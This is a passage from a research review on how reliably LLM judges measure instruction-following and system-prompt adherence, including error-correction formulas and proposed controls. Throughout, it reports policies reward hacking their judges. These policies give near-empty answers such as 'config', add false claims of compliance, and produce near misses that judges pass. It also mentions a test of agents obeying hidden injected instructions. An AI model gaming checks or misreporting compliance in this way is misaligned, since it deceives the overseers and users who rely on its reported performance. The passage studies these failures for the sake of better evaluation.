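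GPT-5.6 Sol also compared responses from CaLIF and plain training side by side, in both orders. CaLIF had a win rate of 78.10%, with ties and inconsistent verdicts counting as half a win. The result therefore doesn't depend on the 10-point scale, but this comparison can't reveal a bias that affects both kinds of judgment.

Some of the evidence doesn't require a judge. Plain training made Qwen3-1.7B's responses much shorter, and their average likelihood given the request alone fell from −1.50 to −5.91. Likelihood is weaker evidence that CaLIF's answers are good, because CaLIF rewards it directly. Readers can also see from the published examples that "config" explains nothing.

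The judge's ratings are also more trustworthy here than they would be for policies trained against judges. Neither plain training nor CaLIF used a judge's score, so the policies could not learn what GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly rewards. A bias towards long answers could still raise CaLIF's ratings, but it would not explain why so many passing responses contain almost no answer. The fall from 4.51 to 2.96 is therefore convincing, but the difference between 4.51 and 4.59 is too small to show that CaLIF improved quality.

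### Combining programs and judges

*VerIF* (2025) tested programs and judges on pairs of responses where one followed the instructions better. Programs were more accurate on length and keywords, and a judge was more accurate on style and content. Using each for the constraints it suited worked better than using either for everything.

A judge and a program can also check a single constraint together. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abstract that must have at least 100 words. A judge first finds the abstract in the response, and a program then counts its words. Using both guards against a program counting the whole response or a judge miscounting. But if the judge selects the wrong passage, the program counts the wrong words. In the paper's tests, the best model met every constraint in only 27.2% of instructions.

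Adding a judge catches responses that don't answer only if one of its criteria requires an answer. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) use programs to check form and a judge to check meaning. They deliberately measure compliance separately from task success, and note that a model can be "compliant but inaccurate".

*ComplexIF* uses programs to grade one set of tasks and judges to grade another. The programs grade 1,245 tasks with constraints from IFBench, so a response that meets the constraints without answering can still pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on these tasks, passing 48.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 led on the tasks that judges grade with rubrics, which cover qualities such as tone and fit to the audience. Comparing the two scores can show that a model is better at form than at meaning, but it can't show whether a particular response both met its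 constraints and answered the task.

Changing the judge also moved a model's rubric score by 7.1 points on average, although the models stayed in nearly the same order. *ComplexIF* therefore recommends checking format with programs and meaning with judges, and comparing only models scored by the same judges.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, rewarded a response during training only if it passed the program checks, met a judge's criteria for qualities such as style, and passed the judge's separate check of whether it fulfilled the intent of the request. To measure reward hacking, they wrote trap prompts that tempt a model to take known shortcuts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a program checks whether the response just copies the placeholder from the instructions. The trap prompts did not count toward the reward, so training did not reward the model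 for avoiding them.

With program checks as the only reward, the policy took the shortcut in up to 65.74% of the traps. Adding the judge's criteria helped only slightly. Guo and colleagues report that the intent check reduced the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without it, a policy scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.43% for their best model trained with it, so the higher score came with more reward hacking. The traps detect only four kinds of shortcut and would probably miss a one-word answer such as "config".

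*LIFT* includes the task in its score. Each prompt asks for a document, and the constraints include facts or topics that particular sections must cover. Programs check features such as language and keyword counts, and Gemma-4-31B judges the content. A policy trained on this combined score kept writing responses with median lengths of 389 to 533.5 words. These prompts ask for longer texts than IFTrain's, but responses also stayed reasonably long in a version with shorter prompts in the style of IFEval.

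*LIFT* states that a response meeting only the formatting constraints would score close to zero. Its formula doesn't support this, because most of the score is an average over program-checked and judged constraints together. If a prompt had equal numbers of each, such a response could get about half the credit. Training can still favour real answers, because they score higher.

The judge is still the weak point. Human annotators checked 305 verdicts on content and found 78 cases where the response had failed. The judge, Gemma-4-31B, had passed 45 of these, a false-positive rate of 58%, even though it saw only the relevant part of each document. When it saw the whole document and the full list of instructions, it passed 68 of the 78, or 87%. Splitting a response into sections makes it easier to judge, but a policy trained on this score could still get credit for content it didn't write.

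## How far to trust a reported gain in system-prompt adherence

A program can't check whether a chatbot kept the tone its developer asked for, so most published gains in following system prompts depend on a judge. One of the few gains reported separately for system prompts comes from RIFL, a training method that He and colleagues introduced with AdvancedIF. They used RIFL to train Llama 4 Maverick and compared the trained model with the original. All scores are percentages.

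| Test | Grader | Llama 4 Maverick | With RIFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | o3-mini | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier turns | o3-mini | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, complex single messages | o3-mini | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, average | o3-mini | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | o3-mini | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | programs | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The largest gain was 9.1 points, on system prompts. That is about 46 more passing responses out of 507, or roughly three standard errors, so luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. For comparison, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 53.8 in this category and GPT-5 scored 72.8.

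### Evidence for and against the gain

The reward came from a fine-tuned Maverick, but a different judge graded the benchmark, so a trick that worked only on Maverick would not have raised these scores. The training rubrics included the two criteria meant to stop self-praise and cut-off responses. The score also rose on MultiChallenge, a multi-turn conversation benchmark that other researchers built.

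IFEval can't confirm or refute the gain, because the model already scored 90% on it and it has no system prompts. Its scores do offer some reassurance that the gain didn't come from claims of compliance. When Liu and Wang's policy learned to end its responses with summaries and claims of compliance, the average of its strict and loose IFEval scores fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. He and colleagues report the same average for RIFL, and it did not fall.

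The main gap is that He and colleagues report no human grading of either model's benchmark responses. Without human grades or a false-positive rate for o3-mini, readers can't tell how many passes are mistakes.

The evaluation was also less independent of the training than the change of judge suggests. Both judges used the same prompt, and the same data company wrote both the training prompts and the benchmark. The MultiChallenge gain amounts to about 8 of 273 prompts, which could easily be chance, and o3-mini graded that benchmark too.

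He and colleagues report one score per setting, so it is also unclear how much the scores vary between training runs. When they gave partial credit for each criterion instead of the all-or-nothing reward, the system-prompt score was 46.5. The score on single messages fell to 49.8, well below the untrained model's, while the score on instructions from earlier turns rose to 64.4. Part of these large changes may be specific to the run.

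*RubricEval* provides some outside evidence about o3-mini, since 1,091 of its 1,468 system-prompt items come from AdvancedIF. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing gives 50%. o3-mini scored 89.1% on the easier system-prompt items and 62.5% on the harder ones. For the harder items, the published results give exactly the same figures for another judge, Qwen3-235B, so one of the two entries may be a mistake. On hard items in the other three categories, o3-mini scored between 70% and 77%.

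These figures probably understate o3-mini's accuracy on ordinary criteria, because the researchers had four judges grade each response and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The labels also came from judge models, and matched human judgments on 85% of a sample of 160. Still, the results show that o3-mini makes many mistakes on close calls.

### What constant errors do to a comparison

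Suppose a model truly passes a share *t* of the prompts. The judge credits a share *s* of these true passes and a share *f* of the failures, where *f* is the false-positive rate. The measured pass rate *p* is the sum of the two groups:

$$p = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

If *t* = 0.40, *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10 for 1,000 prompts, the judge credits 360 of the 400 true passes and 60 of the 600 failures, so the measured pass rate is 42%.

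Now suppose the judge has the same *s* and *f* for two models, A and B. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$p_B - p_A = (s - f)\,(t_B - t_A)$$

For any imperfect judge that passes good responses more often than bad ones, *s* − *f* lies between 0 and 1, so constant error rates shrink a true difference. With the rates above, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8. If there is no true difference, the measured difference is also zero, apart from chance. This is the best argument for trusting comparisons made with an imperfect judge, but it requires the error rates to be the same for both models.

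### What changing errors can do

Suppose the model still truly passes 40% of prompts after training, but its failures have become more convincing, so *f* rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The judge still credits 360 true passes, but it now credits 150 of the 600 failures, up from 60. The measured pass rate rises from 42% to 51%, even though the true pass rate is unchanged.

These figures are deliberately close to RIFL's, but they show only what could have happened. The published scores are also consistent with *s* staying at 0.90 and *f* at 0.10, in which case the reported gain of 9.1 points would represent a true gain of 11.4.

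Some kinds of training could plausibly raise the false-positive rate by 15 points. One round of Zhou's self-play training raised it by 9 to 20 points for three unfamiliar judges. But that policy learned from its own verdicts with no safeguards, so such a large rise seems less likely with RIFL. RIFL probably did improve adherence to system prompts, but nobody has measured by how much.

The false-positive rate can also rise without any misleading text. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a failing response passes only if the judge mistakenly answers "yes" for every criterion it misses. Suppose the judge wrongly credits each missed criterion 25% of the time, independently, and makes no other mistakes. It then passes 25% of the responses that miss one criterion and about 6% of those that miss two. If 20% of failing responses miss one criterion and the rest miss two, *f* is 0.10. If training improves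 the model so that every failing response misses only one, *f* rises to 0.25, even though no more of the model's responses follow every instruction.

A judge's error rates can differ between models even if neither model was trained against a judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma than when grading Qwen.

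### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for the true pass rate gives the correction:

$$t = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

With the new false-positive rate, the example gives (0.51 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.40, which is correct. With the old rate, it gives 0.51, so the correction would show an 11-point gain that doesn't exist.

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to judges and adds confidence intervals. The method requires responses that people have labelled as passes or failures, with the passes used to estimate *s* and the failures to estimate *f*. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 points, assuming unlimited test prompts.

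Comparing two models takes more. Suppose people labelled 100 passes and 100 failures from each model in the worked example, and the judge graded 507 responses from each. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% interval for the corrected gain would extend about 13 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish RIFL's reported gain from zero. If people instead used the same 400 labels on random responses and ignored the judge, the interval would extend about 10 points. Grading all 1,014 responses by hand would reduce it to about 6. (These figures treat the two sets of responses as independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would usually narrow the intervals.)

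Running the judge on more responses helps only up to a point. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that extra automatic verdicts can't remove the uncertainty from having few human labels.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled responses differ from the test responses, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is correct. Training a model against a judge can break this condition by making some wrong responses more convincing than others. In Fiedler's biology test, applying one set of error rates to both models made the result worse, leaving Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind.

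PPI++ was the most reliable method Fiedler tested. People grade a sample of each model's own responses, and the method uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining responses to adjust the average of the human grades. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends that researchers report a judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when the rates differ.

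Researchers who do apply the correction may still have to assume that error rates measured on labelled examples also hold for the rest of the data. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study from another field, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its classifications of 65,704 pairs, including a type missing from the labelled set, and they acknowledge that this step is untested.

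The formula also can't recover failures that a judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes customer-facing agents for which a judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. In that case, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less.

### How recent benchmarks test their judges

Benchmarks now often publish some test of their judge, but the result depends heavily on which failures the test includes.

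In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested judges for a benchmark of 50-turn conversations in which users set constraints. For each of 500 pairs of constraints and tasks, they had commercial models write one response that satisfied the constraint and one that deliberately violated it. The chosen judge, gpt-oss-120b, passed 0.7% of the violations and failed 11.5% of the compliant responses.

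That false-positive rate is very low, but a deliberate violation is probably easier to spot than an honest near miss. The researchers had also removed constraints on which the judges, including gpt-oss-120b, often disagreed. The test used single responses rather than long conversations like those in the benchmark.

For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) chose violations that were hard to detect. Their 318 customer-service dialogues come with guidelines much like those in a developer's system prompt. They created violations by secretly changing some of the guidelines that the simulated agent followed, favouring changes whose effects another judge had missed. The table shows the percentage of violations each judge missed.

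| Judge | Healthcare | Insurance | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6 | 73.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 45.1 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | 22.3 | 16.1 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned for this task | 11.3 | 13.4 | 11.5 |

The researchers examined 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 70% of them, it matched the agent's turn to the wrong guideline. In another 16%, it accepted behaviour that resembled what the guideline required but was not equivalent, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the customer to a person.

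These rates would be too high for ordinary violations, and the 0.7% is probably too low for near misses. A policy trained against a judge is more likely to produce near misses, since training removes the failures that the judge catches.

MOSAIC, the benchmark that Purpura and colleagues published in January 2026, places up to 20 constraints in the system prompt. Programs check some of the constraints, and GPT-4o-mini scores the rest from 1 to 10. The researchers convert each score to a pass or fail, with half marks enough to pass. On 250 responses, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. The researchers do not report how many of the disagreements were false positives.

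That missing figure matters because GPT-4o-mini marked several constraints as met almost every time. All seven models scored above 99% for avoiding contradictions and using unambiguous language. These scores are weak evidence, because GPT-4o-mini detected only 15% to 27% of the violations in Yang and colleagues' test. They may still be right, since these are easy instructions to follow in a short marketing email.

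*TraceDance* (2026), a benchmark built from real uses of AI agents, shows how good agreement with human annotators can hide this problem. A panel of judges agreed with the annotators on 81.0% of pass-or-fail decisions, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the annotators passed only 44.7% of the responses that the panel passed. The published percentages correspond to 168 ratings, with 28 human passes and 140 failures. The panel passed 17 of the 28 and 21 of the 140. Its false-positive rate was only 15%, but there were so many failures that most of its passes were mistakes.

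None of these benchmarks reports testing its judge on responses that break an instruction but claim to have followed it. The failures in *RubricEval* came from ordinary models, those in *SEQUOR* from models told to break a constraint, and those in *CompliBench* from agents following altered guidelines. A few of these failures may include such claims by chance, but no published figure separates them. The evidence that such claims can fool judges comes from training experiments, and nobody has checked whether they fool the judges in these benchmarks.

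### Judges that can't see the instructions

A judge that hasn't seen the system prompt has little chance of checking whether a response follows it. AdvancedIF's judge reads the whole conversation and a rubric, but many general-purpose judges receive only the user's message and the response. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) measured what happens when a model acts on feedback from a judge that lacks the instructions. All three authors work for the company Hosho, and the prompts are available only on request. But IFEval's public program computed the scores, so the main result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

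Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B wrote 1,080 responses to IFEval prompts and met 84% of the constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash then criticised each response without seeing the prompt, and the model that had written the response revised it. The revised responses met only 70% of the constraints. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, their responses met 87%.

The models fixed nearly as many constraints with the feedback (90) as without it (98), but with it they broke 331 constraints that they had already met, compared with 56 without it. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the models broke the rest while editing something else. On a subset of 300 responses, two more rounds of feedback lowered the share of constraints met further, from 73% after the first round to 68% after the third.

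Hiding the entire prompt is an extreme case. In a follow-up test closer to a real system prompt, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. Revision then lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, leaving it 13.9 points below the result without feedback. Kumar and colleagues had not planned this test, but two repeat runs gave almost the same result. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and the whole prompt hidden, the loss was 9.2 points.

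Showing the judge the prompt stopped its feedback from doing harm but added little benefit. Feedback from an informed Gemini judge raised the share by 3.8 points, compared with 2.5 for revision without feedback, and on the smaller subset it did no better than revision alone. Hiding the question helped some judges of maths answers, but they had a reference answer to compare with, while the judges here had nothing to replace the missing instructions.

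The experiment involved revision, not training, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from such a judge. But it gives readers a reason to check what input the judge received before considering the judge's accuracy.

### Controls to ask for

In the simplest control, researchers give the judge a null response, either a blank or the same irrelevant sentence for every prompt, and report how often it passes. This takes one extra run, and it would have exposed the judges that accepted near-empty answers. Researchers should report the pass rate for whole responses as well as for individual criteria, because a blank does satisfy some criteria, such as an instruction never to quote a price. A judge that rejects null responses may still accept more convincing failures.

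A more specific control is to take responses that human graders failed, add a sentence to each claiming that it followed every instruction, and grade them again. The share that changes from fail to pass measures how much the claim alone raises the false-positive rate. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy of each response would show whether any extra text has the same effect. No one seems to have published this test for system prompts. The closest result is Fan and Yoon's deletion experiment, which did not separate claims of compliance from other generic statements.

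Researchers can also strip self-evaluation from the trained model's responses before grading and report the scores with and without it. A large gap would suggest that the judge was rewarding the commentary. In *OPD Before RL*, telling the judge to ignore self-evaluation roughly halved the average score. The original score still matters, because users would see the commentary and it might push a response over a word limit. Stripping does not help against invented rules or near misses.

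Grading the responses again with a judge from another model family can reveal weaknesses specific to the first judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, regraded every model's responses with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared both with the same human annotators as the main judge. The second judge should also have a different prompt, which RIFL's evaluation did not use.

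Agreement among judges is not enough to confirm a gain, because judges can share a bias. For *INFUSE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents obey instructions hidden in the material they read, three people labelled 219 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. A committee of judges identified 95% of the cases in which people said the agent had obeyed, while GPT-4o-mini alone identified 60%. Those cases came from ordinary agents, but a policy trained against one judge can also fool others, so verdicts on its responses need a separate check against human labels.

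The most informative control is therefore to have people grade samples of the model's outputs from before and after training, without knowing which version wrote a response or what the judge decided. Their labels give a direct estimate of the gain and show whether the judge's error rates changed. For RIFL's system-prompt result, grading every response from both versions would take about 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, since the rubrics average almost ten criteria. Grading a random sample of 200 responses from each version would take about 4,000 decisions, but the estimated gain would still be uncertain by about 10 points either way.
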